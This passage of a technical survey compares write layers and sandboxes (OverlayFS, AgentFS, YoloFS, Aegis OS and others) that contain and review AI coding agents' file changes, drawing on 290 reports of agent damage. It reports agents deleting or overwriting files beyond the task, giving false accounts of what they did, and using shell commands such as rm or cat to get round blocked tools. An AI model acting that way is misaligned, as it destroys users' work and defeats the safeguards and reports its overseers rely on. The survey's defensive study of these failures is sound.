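The group had to resolve a conflict themselves when they upgraded an Apache web server to support encrypted connections. They installed and ran the new server inside the layer, on a different network port, while the old server continued to serve visitors. The upgrade worked, but the commit failed because both servers had written to the access and error logs. The researchers dropped the new server's log entries and committed everything else. That choice was easy because nobody needed the log of a test, but choosing between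 two versions of a price list, for example, would be much harder.

Making outside programs wait would prevent such conflicts, but it would also let the isolated program disrupt the rest of the computer, which Alcatraz is designed to prevent. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) describes TxOS, a modified Linux that does sometimes make them wait. A programmer marks where a transaction begins and ends. If an outside program tries to change something the transaction has used, TxOS either suspends the outside program or aborts the transaction. Installing software this way took about 10% longer, and TxOS could roll back a failed installation without disturbing other programs' updates.

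This works well for an installation that lasts a few seconds, but in the shop, the owner's spreadsheet program might freeze from 10:20 until the commit at 10:40. Porter and colleagues warn against letting a long transaction tie up the system's resources indefinitely.

Conflicts can arise when more than one program writes to the same file. Jain and colleagues counted such files. On one researcher's computer, there were 173 out of 30,353 files written over 29 days. On a server, there were 88,154 out of 151,856 over 20 days, mostly because several mail programs were working together on the same files. An agent and its user may be closer to the mail programs, since they often work on the same project at the same time. But the counts overstate the number of conflicts, because two programs can write to the same file weeks apart without causing one.

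### Applying the changes

Once the layer is allowed to commit, it has to reproduce the program's changes on the real disk. Copying every file from temporary storage isn't enough. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a program renames file `a` to `b` and then edits it. Copying the result adds `b` to the real disk but leaves the old `a` in place.

The layer could instead log every change and replay the whole log at commit. This gives the right result but wastes a lot of work, because programs create and delete many temporary files and the replay does the same.

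Alcatraz combines the two methods. It takes each file's contents from temporary storage and keeps a short record of which files and names the program created or removed. It removes entries that cancel out, such as the creation and deletion of the same temporary file. At the commit, it applies the remaining entries in a workable order, for example creating a folder before putting files in it. It locks the affected files until it has finished, so no other program uses a half-updated set.

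Sun and colleagues compared the commit times, in seconds:

| Task | Replaying the full log | Alcatraz's method |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a document | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Archiving a folder | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Postmark | 225 | 0.07 |
| Compiling Am-utils | 16.9 | 0.35 |

Postmark created 1,515 files and deleted the same number. Replaying the log repeated all that work, while Alcatraz's method had almost no changes left to apply. Coding agents often compile programs and run tests, which also produce many temporary files, so they should benefit similarly.

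### Conflict checks in current agent software

Agent software now uses several checks similar to the timestamp test. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that rejects any edit to a file that has changed since the agent last read it, and tells the agent to read the file again. This catches conflicts while the agent can still adapt, rather than at the end of a long run. But the check is part of the editing tool, so it wouldn't cover a script that changes the same file from the shell.

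*StagedWorkspace* (2026), a system for agents that work with documents, records a hash of the original file with every change the agent proposes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents do. The system then combines the agent's changes with any human edits into a plan for the commit and a list of conflicts.

Hashing or comparing every file can be slow. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a layer for coding agents that skips a file if its size and modification time match those of the original copy. For a project of 1,000 files, this cut the time to list the changes from 542 milliseconds to 7. An agent could hide an edit from the list by keeping the file the same size and restoring its old modification time, but Aegis OS wouldn't commit that edit to the real disk either.

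Aegis OS also merges changes in more cases than Alcatraz does. If the real file hasn't changed since the agent's run began, the agent's version replaces it. Otherwise, Aegis OS compares the original, the current real file and the agent's version line by line. It keeps both sets of changes if they affect different lines, but stops before altering any real file if they affect the same lines. In Zhao's tests, it caught all 10 such conflicts.

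Merging by line lets the owner and the agent work on the same price list, but edits to different lines can still be inconsistent. Suppose line 40 of `prices.csv` lists the price of a gift box, which should equal the total price of its items. The agent adds up the items and updates the box price, while the owner raises the price of one of those items, a candle on line 3. The merge accepts both edits, and the box price is now too low. Alcatraz would have reported a conflict, because the owner changed the file after the agent read it.

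To catch such cases, Aegis OS can run a command of the user's choice on the merged files before it commits them. With this check, it also caught all 10 of Zhao's test cases in which edits to different lines broke the code. Software projects often have tests that can serve as the command. The shop owner would have to write a command that compares the price of the gift box with its contents, and think of doing so before anything went wrong.

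## How are write layers for AI agents built?

Alcatraz kept the contents of changed files in temporary storage, along with a short record of the names that a program created or removed. Layers for agents store changes in other ways, and the method largely determines how much work renames and snapshots take.

### OverlayFS

OverlayFS is part of the Linux kernel, and some recent agent systems use it to hold changes for review. It is a union filesystem, which shows two folder trees as one. The lower tree is the base, and the upper tree receives the changes. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, gives the command that combines them. For the shop's folder, it would look like this:

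`mount -t overlay overlay -olowerdir=/shop,upperdir=/changes,workdir=/work /agent`

The agent works in `/agent`, where it sees `/shop` and `/changes` merged. OverlayFS needs the empty folder `/work` for its own use. If `/shop` and `/changes` both contain a file with the same name, the agent sees the one in `/changes`. Folders with the same name appear as one folder containing the files from both.

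Like ThinApp, OverlayFS copies a base file when a program first opens it for writing. It copies the whole file to `/changes`, with the same owner and permissions, even if the agent adds only one line.

Deletions need a marker, because otherwise the lower version would still be visible. When the agent deletes a base file, OverlayFS puts a whiteout in the upper tree, a special entry with the same name that hides both itself and the base file. If the build script in step C deletes the `images` folder and then creates a new one with the same name, OverlayFS marks the new folder as opaque so that the old images don't reappear inside it.

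Renaming a base file requires copying it because the upper tree has the same layout as the base. Zhong and colleagues explain that OverlayFS copies the file to the upper tree, moves the copy to the new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. Renaming a 2 GB product video would therefore copy 2 GB, even though its contents haven't changed.

By default, OverlayFS refuses to rename a base folder and returns the error programs get when they try to move something between disks. The `mv` command then copies the folder and everything in it. With the optional `redirect_dir` setting, OverlayFS allows the rename and stores a pointer to the folder's old location, but this doesn't help with single files.

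Snapshots are harder still because the upper tree holds only the latest state. If the agent edits `prices.csv` twice, the second version replaces the first. To keep the first, the harness has to freeze the upper tree before the second edit, treat it as another lower tree and put an empty upper tree on top. DeltaBox, a system for saving and restoring agents' work, stacks OverlayFS layers this way. But after 40 snapshots, OverlayFS may have to search 42 trees (the current upper tree, the 40 frozen ones and the base) to find a file that the agent never touched.

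OverlayFS also assumes that nobody else changes the base while the overlay is in use. Brown warns that such changes "are not allowed". They won't crash the system, but what the agent sees afterwards is undefined. Alcatraz's timestamp test was designed for an owner who keeps working in the same folder. With OverlayFS alone, the shop owner would have to leave the real files untouched until the agent finished.

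### AgentFS

AgentFS, from the database company Turso, stores an agent's files in SQLite, a database format that keeps all its tables in one ordinary file.

Programs can work with files in the database without being modified. Enberg's *AgentFS with FUSE* describes how AgentFS uses FUSE, a part of Linux that lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem. When the agent runs `git` or `grep`, the kernel passes each file request to AgentFS, which answers it from the database. The kernel also caches recent reads and writes in memory, which means many requests don't have to go to AgentFS.

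The table lists the main parts of the database, following version 0.4 of the format as given by nbbaier, in *Agent Filesystem Specification*.

| Database table | Contents |
|---|---|
| `fs_inode` | Each file's number, size, permissions and times |
| `fs_dentry` | Each file's name, its folder and its number |
| `fs_data` | File contents, in chunks of 4,096 bytes |
| `fs_whiteout` | Paths of deleted base files |
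| `fs_origin` | The numbers that copied files had in the base |
| `kv_store` | The agent's settings and notes |
| `tool_calls` | A log of the agent's tool calls |

Suppose the agent writes a new `prices.csv` of 10,000 bytes. AgentFS gives it a number, say 57, and adds a row to `fs_dentry` that links the name to that number. It stores the contents in `fs_data` as two full chunks and a last one of 1,808 bytes. If a program reads the file from byte 5,000 onwards, AgentFS goes to the second chunk and skips its first 904 bytes.

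The agent can start with an empty database, or AgentFS can lay the database over a real folder. For the second case, Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* describes a command, `agentfs run`, that starts an agent on top of the current folder. When the agent asks for a file, AgentFS takes these steps:

1. It looks for the file in the database and returns it if it is there.
2. If not, it checks whether `fs_whiteout` lists the path. If so, it reports that the file doesn't exist.
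3. Otherwise, it looks in the real folder.

AgentFS copies a whole file into the database on the first write, as OverlayFS does with its upper tree. The kernel tracks files by number and could report a file as missing if its number changed after the copy, so AgentFS uses the `fs_origin` table to keep reporting the original number.

On a Mac, FUSE would require users to install a kernel extension, so AgentFS instead runs a small file server on the computer and connects the agent to it as if it were a network drive.

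The `agentfs diff` command lists the changes, and the user can discard them by deleting the database file. Committing them takes more work, and Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* tells users to apply them "manually or via script". Another Turso guide suggests asking the agent to upload its work to a separate branch in Git, the version-control system, where a person can review it. This suits programmers, who often review each other's work that way. The shop owner would have to copy the new price list out of the layer, and nothing would check whether someone had edited the real list in the meantime.

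#### Snapshots and the log of tool calls

To take a snapshot, the user copies the database file. This is simple but has two weaknesses when the database is layered over a real folder. The copy contains only the agent's changes, so if the owner edits other files in the folder, restoring the copy won't bring back what the agent originally saw. A copy made while the agent is working may also miss the latest writes, because the kernel holds them in memory before passing them to AgentFS.

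The `tool_calls` table has a row for each tool call, with the tool's name, settings, result or error, and start and finish times. For the shop, the table could show that the agent created a discount code in step D, which a list of changed files would not show. Recording the call wouldn't cancel the code, but the owner would know to do so.

However, the log can be incomplete or altered. According to Turso, developers record what the agent does through AgentFS's programming library, so the log is reliable only if the harness calls the library correctly. The specification also says to add a row only when a tool call finishes. If the computer crashed during step E, the log might not show emails that had already gone out. The specification forbids changing or deleting rows, but the table's definition doesn't prevent a program from doing so.

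#### How close is this to a single virtual file?

AgentFS is closer than application virtualization to the popular idea of redirecting every disk write into one file. `agentfs run` keeps captured changes in a single file, while ThinApp, an application virtualization tool, keeps them in an ordinary folder.

According to AgentFS's own description, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, everything an agent does is in one database file. That is nearly true of an agent that starts with an empty database and works only there, but `agentfs run` leaves some real folders writable so that programs work normally. In Turso's example with Claude Code, these include the agent's own settings, a package installer's cache and `~/.local`, where Linux users often keep programs. The temporary folder `/tmp` stays writable too. Deleting the database won't undo changes in these places. ThinApp had similar exceptions for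 documents and network drives, but AgentFS prints most of its list when the session starts.

### BranchFS

*Fork, Explore, Commit* describes BranchFS, which also uses FUSE but keeps changes in folders. When an agent makes several attempts at a task in parallel, each attempt gets a branch with its own folder for changed files. An attempt can split into smaller ones, each with its own branch.

When a program in a branch requests a file, BranchFS checks that branch, then its parent, and so on down to the base. Whiteouts, which *Fork, Explore, Commit* calls tombstones, hide deleted files. The parent is read-only while it has active branches, so nothing underneath them changes.

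When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies that branch's deletions to the parent, copies its changed files there and invalidates the other branches, because they started from a state that no longer exists. This avoids merging, but any useful work in the other branches is wasted.

BranchFS creates a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the base has 100 files or 10,000, because it only has to create an empty folder. Committing 1 MB of changes takes 2.1 milliseconds. The prototype has some gaps, including one that affects safety. If a symbolic link (a file that points to another path) in the branch gives the full path of a file outside the branch, programs that follow the link reach the real file, and a write could change it.

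A snapshot in BranchFS is a new branch on top of the current one, so a search may have to cover more places as the agent takes more snapshots. OverlayFS has the same problem.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to avoid both costly renames and growing stacks of snapshots. Their main idea was to store the contents of changed files separately from the files' names. YoloFS has three parts:

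- The **flat file store** is a folder of new and changed files. Each has a number instead of its usual name, and the folder's layout has nothing to do with the base.
- The **override tree** is a map in the kernel's memory that shows where to find any path the agent has affected. A path can lead to a numbered file in the store, to a location in the base or to nothing, which means that the agent deleted it. If a path has no entry, YoloFS looks it up in the base as usual.
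- The **session journal** is a file on disk. Whenever the override tree changes, YoloFS adds a record to the end of the journal.

#### Six system calls

Zhong and colleagues trace six system calls through these structures. The table shows the same calls with files from the shop. The folder `lists` contains `draft.csv`, `prices.csv` and `costs.csv`. The agent writes new prices into `draft.csv`, replaces `prices.csv` with it and moves `lists` into a new folder called `archive`.

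| System call | Change to the override tree | Journal record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `lists/draft.csv` and empty it | `lists/draft.csv` leads to stored file 1, which is empty | Stage |
| 2. Write the new prices | None (the data goes into stored file 1) | None |
| 3. Delete `lists/prices.csv` | `lists/prices.csv` leads to nothing | Delete |
| 4. Rename `lists/draft.csv` to `lists/prices.csv` | `lists/prices.csv` leads to stored file 1, and `lists/draft.csv` to nothing | Rename |
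| 5. Create the folder `archive` | `archive` leads to stored item 2, an empty folder | Stage |
| 6. Rename `lists` to `archive/june` | `archive/june` leads to the base folder `lists`, and `lists` to nothing | Rename |

In the last call, the entries for the two files move along with their folder. If the agent now opens `archive/june/prices.csv`, it gets stored file 1. If it opens `archive/june/costs.csv`, YoloFS finds no entry for that file, but the entry for `archive/june` leads to the base folder `lists`. YoloFS therefore opens the original `lists/costs.csv`.

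YoloFS didn't copy the contents of any file during these six calls. It copies a base file when a program opens it to change only part of it, but never copies a file just to rename it.

For the review, a separate program replays the journal to rebuild the override tree and compares the result with the base. The owner would see that the agent moved `lists` to `archive/june`, deleted the draft and changed the price list. In step C, each deleted image would likewise get a deletion record and stay in the base until the commit.

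At the commit, the program puts the stored files in place, moves the renamed base files and removes the deleted ones. The order of these changes can matter. If the agent swapped the names of two files, for example, moving one straight to its new name would overwrite the other, so the program first moves both to temporary names.

The kernel rejects commit requests from the agent's own processes. However, the commit Zhong and colleagues describe has no check like Alcatraz's timestamp test, so if the owner edits the real price list during the run, YoloFS could replace it with the agent's version.

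#### Snapshots and travel

A snapshot in YoloFS is just a marker in the journal. By default, YoloFS adds one after every command the agent runs, then shows the agent which files the command changed. To make this quick, YoloFS also stores in each journal record where the affected path led before the change. It can then work out what one command did from that command's records, without replaying the journal from the beginning.

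YoloFS must also keep the old contents. It counts the markers and records the current count with each stored file it creates. Suppose the agent writes the new prices in step B, and the build script in step C then rounds them. The stored price list dates from before the latest marker, so YoloFS makes a new copy for the script to change and keeps the unrounded version. If the script opens the list for writing again before the next marker, YoloFS reuses that copy.

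Zhong and colleagues call the return to an earlier state "travel". Suppose the agent sees that step C deleted the images, and it travels to the snapshot from just after step B. The program replays the journal up to that snapshot and gives the kernel the resulting override tree, so the images reappear. The journal keeps its records of step C, and YoloFS adds a travel marker after them.

The agent now edits the build script to leave the images alone, then reads a note explaining that the old images were meant to be deleted. It can travel again, this time to the snapshot from after step C. The program uses the travel markers to work out which records lead to that state. It includes the records of steps B and C but not those of the script edit. The owner can still see the abandoned edit during the review. By contrast, some older filesystems, such as ZFS, erase everything after the snapshot they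 return to, including the evidence of what went wrong.

The kernel needs only the current override tree to find a file, so the number of old snapshots doesn't affect the search. YoloFS keeps the journal and the stored files on disk and can rebuild the tree from them after a crash.

#### Access rules

Snapshots can't undo a read, such as the agent reading the secret key in step A, so YoloFS also controls which files the agent can access. A rule for a path can allow all access, deny all access, or allow only reading and running. It can also make YoloFS ask the user about every access or only about writes. A rule for a folder applies to everything inside it, except files and subfolders that have their own rules.

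Most permission systems require the user to make these decisions in advance. YoloFS can wait until a program tries to access the file, then pause the program and show the user the path, the program's name and whether the access is a read or a write. The user's answer can apply once or become a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access. The agent can't change the rules or answer its own requests, and the journal records each request and refusal for the review.

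The user therefore doesn't have to guess a command's effects from its text, and a rule about a file applies to any command that tries to open it.

The protection still depends on which files the user chooses to put behind a permission prompt. YoloFS prompts the user by default about files in their home folder, but in Zhong and colleagues' tests, work inside the project folder needed no permission. If the shop's settings file is in the project folder, the agent could read the key without permission unless the owner had set a rule for that file.

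### Speed

Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with OverlayFS, BranchFS and Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem that served as the base in their tests. They first read and wrote a 1 GB file already in the layer, 4 KB at a time. The table shows how each layer's speed differed from Ext4 alone.

| Task | Ext4 (GB/s) | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in order, from disk | 0.5 | 0% | +1% | −3% |
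| Reading in order, from memory | 2.5 | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Writing in order | 0.9 | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Reading at random, from disk | 0.03 | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Reading at random, from memory | 2.3 | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Writing at random | 0.8 | −1% | −12% | −84% |

YoloFS was about as fast as Ext4 throughout. BranchFS was much slower except when the disk was the bottleneck. It was also more than 20 times slower than the others at operations on names and folders, such as renaming and listing.

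*Fork, Explore, Commit* reports much better results for BranchFS, with writes slightly faster than on the ordinary disk. The two sets of figures are compatible. The BranchFS test used 64 KB requests, and each request through FUSE adds a fixed overhead, so 4 KB requests incur it 16 times as often for the same data. BranchFS also doesn't force data onto the disk until the commit, which helped its write speed. Its fastest reads, at 82% of normal speed, came from a shortcut that works only for files the agent hasn't changed.

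The comparison didn't include AgentFS, which also depends on FUSE. Enberg writes that the kernel's cache makes typical operations as fast as on an ordinary disk, but gives no measurements comparing the two.

In a second test, Zhong and colleagues repeatedly overwrote the same ten files, taking a snapshot each time. Creating new files and reading untouched ones became slower with each snapshot in OverlayFS and BranchFS, but not in YoloFS. OverlayFS stopped working at about 50 snapshots because the list of lower trees in the `mount` command had become too long for the kernel. Brown describes a newer interface that lets a program add lower trees one at a time, which would probably allow more snapshots but wouldn't shorten the searches.

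The most realistic test followed a programmer's work on the Linux kernel. It included building the kernel, making a series of changes with a rebuild after each, and committing everything to the base at the end. YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to an initial build that normally takes 20 seconds, then hit a bug and couldn't continue.

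This last result bears on a common defense of slow layers, which is that an agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model. *Fork, Explore, Commit* argues on this basis that BranchFS is fast enough, since the model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds to answer. The argument is reasonable for an agent that edits a few files between answers, as the shop's agent does in step B, but not for builds, which can involve a great many file operations in a single tool call.

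Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, one of the systems they compared, and had to add their own steps to make OverlayFS imitate its features. A setup designed by OverlayFS specialists might perform somewhat better. But the slowdown from stacked layers comes from OverlayFS's design, so tuning is unlikely to remove it.

### Sandlock

YoloFS runs in the kernel, so installing it takes administrator rights, which an employee with a company laptop may not have. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026), who also built BranchFS, describe a sandbox that captures file changes without administrator rights.

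Sandlock uses a Linux feature that pauses chosen system calls and hands them to a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox. When the agent's command opens a file for writing, the supervisor sends the write to a private folder. It also handles deletions and renames, and it merges the private folder with the real one when the command lists files. This design resembles the first version of Alcatraz, which also worked from outside the kernel.

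When the command ends, Sandlock can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. Its dry-run mode shows what a command would change. In step C, the owner could do a dry run of the build script, see that it deletes the images and fix it before running it for real.

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command. Wang and Zheng also found that Redis, a database that works mainly in memory, ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside. But they ran that test with fixed access rules, so it is weak evidence of how much redirecting writes slows a program. The slowdown could be significant, because each intercepted file operation needs a round trip to the supervisor. Sandlock can avoid these round trips by using BranchFS as its store, although Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that BranchFS adds overhead of its own.

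### Aegis OS

Aegis OS gives each agent a private copy of the whole project. The agent works on ordinary files, so opening a file doesn't require a search through layers.

Copying a large project is normally slow, but some disk formats can clone files instead. A clone shares the original file's data on the disk, and the disk stores new data only for the parts that later change. On a Mac, Zhao cloned a project of 1,000 files and 78 MB in 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for the system's own cloning command. Ten agents that each changed 25 of the files needed 19.5 MB of disk space in total, compared with 781 MB for full copies.

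On Linux, the results depend on the filesystem. On Btrfs, which supports clones, Aegis OS took 15.6 milliseconds, and the ordinary `cp` command was faster at 9.9. Ext4 doesn't support clones, so Aegis OS made a full copy. That took 35 milliseconds, which is still quick for a project of this size, but each agent needed another 78 MB.

A snapshot is another clone of the agent's copy. After Zhao deliberately damaged 200 program files, Aegis OS restored them from a snapshot in under 9 milliseconds. Aegis OS keeps the compiler's saved intermediate results outside the copy so the agent doesn't have to rebuild everything after a rollback. A rollback therefore doesn't restore those results if the agent has damaged them.

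Aegis OS also keeps an unchanged clone from the start of the run, which it uses as the original in a three-way merge with the owner's current files. It checks every file before writing any. In ten tests, Zhao tried to commit two files at once, one that merged cleanly and one that didn't. Aegis OS rejected both files each time, so the project never ended up with only half of the agent's changes.

The agent can do anything inside its copy without asking, and the user approves the commit. In 50 scripted tasks with 1,500 tool calls, Zhao compared this with asking before every change. Asking before every change would have interrupted the user 860 times, while asking only at each commit interrupted them 50 times. The user can also approve all commits for a set period, such as an hour, which reduced the interruptions to one.

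Approving commits in advance is risky because an agent could add a command to a file that other software runs automatically. Aegis OS therefore requires separate approval for commits that change any file on a list of such files, including `Makefile`, `package.json` and the scripts that Git runs automatically. It caught all ten of Zhao's attempts to get such a change through. However, the list identifies files by name, so a change to the shop's build script would need separate approval if the script were called `Makefile` but not if it were called `build.sh`.

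## Does a write layer prevent the file damage that agents cause?

A write layer helps only with damage to files, so its value depends on what agents get wrong in practice. The best evidence of these mistakes is the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed before designing YoloFS.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Users filed 205 of them as GitHub issues. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

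The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, where harm occurred, and 49 as exploits, where someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all of them, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

The table shows what happened in the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that didn't contain the answer.

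| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach outside the project? | Yes 42% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

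These figures cover only reported damage. They don't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. They also aren't a fair basis for ranking the products, since a popular product with a public issue tracker will get more reports.

Some of the worst cases began with small errors. One agent copied the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud had left on a computer, then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. Another tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead.

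Overwriting and deletion make up 83% of the cases, and a write layer would have kept the original files in nearly all of them if it covered the affected folders. A layer over the project folder alone would have missed the 42% of cases that involved harm outside the project. YoloFS covers the whole filesystem, while AgentFS leaves some folders outside the project writable. Keeping the original files does not help with the leaks.

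### Why existing safeguards missed it

The harnesses in these reports already had safeguards. Zhong and colleagues found that harness failures contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, model mistakes to 168, and problems with the user's review to 105. Many reports had more than one cause.

Harnesses can restrict their built-in tools, for example by blocking them from reading a certain file. In 77 reports, shell commands bypassed such restrictions. An agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool printed it with `cat`, and one that couldn't delete a file used `rm`.

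To close this gap, most harnesses also check the text of shell commands against a list of patterns. VS Code Copilot has 122 default rules, Codex has 120 and Claude Code has about 150. Such filters failed in 52 reports because a command's text doesn't reliably show its effect. Attackers have used unusual settings to make a permitted command write files or run other programs.

Sandboxes limit what a command can do, however the command is written. Cursor and Codex turn theirs on by default, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot leave the choice to the user. But sandboxes appear in 41 reports, often because they blocked legitimate work such as running a project's tests. The harness then offers to run the command again without the sandbox, and users who see this offer repeatedly may turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also does not protect project files that the agent can write to.

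The last safeguard is the user's approval. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode" that lets the agent do anything without asking. Without that setting, a session can produce hundreds of requests, and people stop reading them. Another 31 reports involved requests that gave the user too little information. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex requests approval for a script that includes an error check, the edit and a search to confirm it. The user can choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, but that would approve every future edit made with that command, in any file.

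Written instructions were no more reliable. Agents ignored them in 38 reports. In 28, the model no longer received the instruction because the harness had removed it when shortening a long conversation. A more capable model might follow instructions better, but it still wouldn't receive the ones that the harness removed.

A write layer avoids several of these problems because it acts on the file change itself, whatever command caused it. The project still appears writable to the agent, so there is less reason to switch the protection off.

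### What the built-in undo features cover

Some coding agents have an undo feature. Unlike a separate write layer, it works on the real files and saves copies that the user can restore. How much it can restore depends on when it saves a copy and which files it includes.

Claude Code's checkpoints leave out most changes made by shell commands. But according to Anthropic's developer documentation, if the agent has already changed a file with an editing tool in the main conversation, rewinding can also undo a later shell command's change to that file. In the shop, this could save `prices.csv` if the agent edited it with an editing tool in step B and the build script altered it in step C. It wouldn't bring back the images, which only the script touched.

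Anthropic lists other gaps. Rewinding usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts to do part of a task, and it skips symbolic and hard links. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one.

Gemini CLI's checkpointing feature is off by default. When it is on, according to Google's *Checkpointing*, the program saves the project's files in a hidden Git repository before running a tool that modifies files, such as `write_file` or `replace`. Restoring a checkpoint returns every project file to its saved state. This should also undo a shell command's changes if a checkpoint from before the command exists, but it would undo any changes the shop owner had made to those files since the checkpoint too.

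In May 2026, OpenAI's *Config basics* listed an "undo" feature for Codex, off by default, that relied on hidden Git snapshots. But a developer had removed those snapshots on April 27, according to *Commit Graph* (2026), a copy of the code's change history. The same change left an undo command that only reports that the feature is unavailable. In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asks for the command back, and another has written an add-on that restores files with Git. OpenAI's *Quickstart* advises users to make their own Git checkpoints before and after each task.

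Cursor automatically saves a checkpoint for each prompt that leads the agent to change code, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*. Cursor says that restoring a checkpoint undoes all the agent's later changes. Checkpoints don't track the user's own edits, and Cursor advises using Git for permanent history. A reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* explains that agents running on Cursor's remote machines have no restore button because their changes aren't in the user's local folder.

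| Agent | When it saves files | Can it undo a shell command's changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At every prompt, for files changed with its editing tools | Usually not |
| Codex | Never, since April 2026 | No |
| Gemini CLI | Before a file-modifying tool runs, if the user has turned this on | Within the project, if an earlier checkpoint exists |
| Cursor | At every prompt that leads to code changes | Unclear |

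Better coverage is possible without a write layer. Cline, another coding agent, saves the project's files whenever it edits a file or runs a command, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. It can therefore undo a script's changes inside the project. But even frequent snapshots can miss files. Kilo takes one around every call to the model but leaves out files that Git ignores, including `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords and keys.

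Relying on Git itself has a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses files outside the repository, and that its history sits in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can delete. The agent can also misuse Git. In one report, Claude Code ran `git reset --hard`, which returns files to their last committed version, and destroyed two days of uncommitted work.

Gemini CLI stores its snapshots in a hidden repository in the user's home folder, so a command that erases that folder would erase the snapshots too. YoloFS keeps its saved files where the agent's commands can't reach them.

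### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects to test whether a write layer helps an agent catch its own mistakes. In each, they asked the agent to run a routine command that also did something destructive. For example, a command to tidy up temporary files also deleted the project's README, and a data migration emptied its spreadsheets.

The commands differed in how easily an agent could foresee the damage. Three ran a single script that the agent could read first. Three used a Makefile, a file of build instructions, that called another script. Two ran scripts nested at least three levels deep, and three were compiled programs with no source code available.

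The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and also tested Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of created, changed and deleted files after each command and could return to an earlier snapshot. The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

| Setup | Undid the damage itself | Asked the user first | Left the damage in place | Didn't run the command |
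|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 0 | 3 (in the layer only) | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex's result looks better than it is. The Codex sandbox blocked each command, but Codex then asked whether to run the command outside the sandbox to finish the task. Nothing in the question indicated that the command would cause damage, so a typical user would probably have agreed.

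With YoloFS, Claude Code usually noticed when changes didn't fit the task. One of the compiled programs was supposed to be a linter, which checks code for mistakes and normally changes nothing. After running it, Claude Code saw that it had deleted two files, called this "unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the earlier snapshot. In another task, a formatter, which should only tidy the layout of code, rewrote two source files and deleted two pages of documentation. Claude Code investigated and undid the changes before it read the script and found that it was destructive.

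This is a large improvement over 0 of 11, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the snapshots. Most of the detection was probably due to the list. A harness could show such a list without a write layer, but the agent would then need another copy of the deleted files to restore them.

In the other three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder, then deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.
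- An installer replaced the project's settings, including its `.env` file, with standard ones. Claude Code judged this "safe and expected".
- A program that was meant to fix configuration files reset them. Claude Code read the new files and took the changes for fixes.

In each case, the damage looked like something the command might reasonably do. Installers often write settings, for example, and only someone who knew that the old settings mattered would object. The real files were still intact, so the user could have rejected the changes. But Claude Code would have presented the task as finished, and the user would have had to disagree with it to reject them.

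The test also covers only mistakes where a command does more than the agent expected. Many of the 290 reports involve an agent that did what it meant to do. In 76 of them, the model pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files the user wanted to archive. In 50, it went beyond the task, as when an agent asked to delete only the files it had created deleted all of the project's code. A list of changes is less likely to alarm an agent that intended them all. The list should help more with the 27 reports of misused tools, such as the misread `~`, where the result would have surprised the agent too.

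The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each. The researchers kept them small to give the agents a better chance of finding the damage in advance, which makes the failures without YoloFS more striking. But small projects also produce short lists of changes, and two deleted files that stand out in a list of three might go unnoticed in a list of 3,000.

The models are also out of date. Claude Code and Copilot ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex ran GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini CLI ran a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models may read scripts more carefully before running them and may be better at spotting suspicious changes afterwards, so the exact score of 8 out of 11 is weak evidence about current agents. The three accepted tasks are more informative, because even a very capable model can't tell from a list of changes whether the owner still wanted the old settings.

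### Interruptions during routine work

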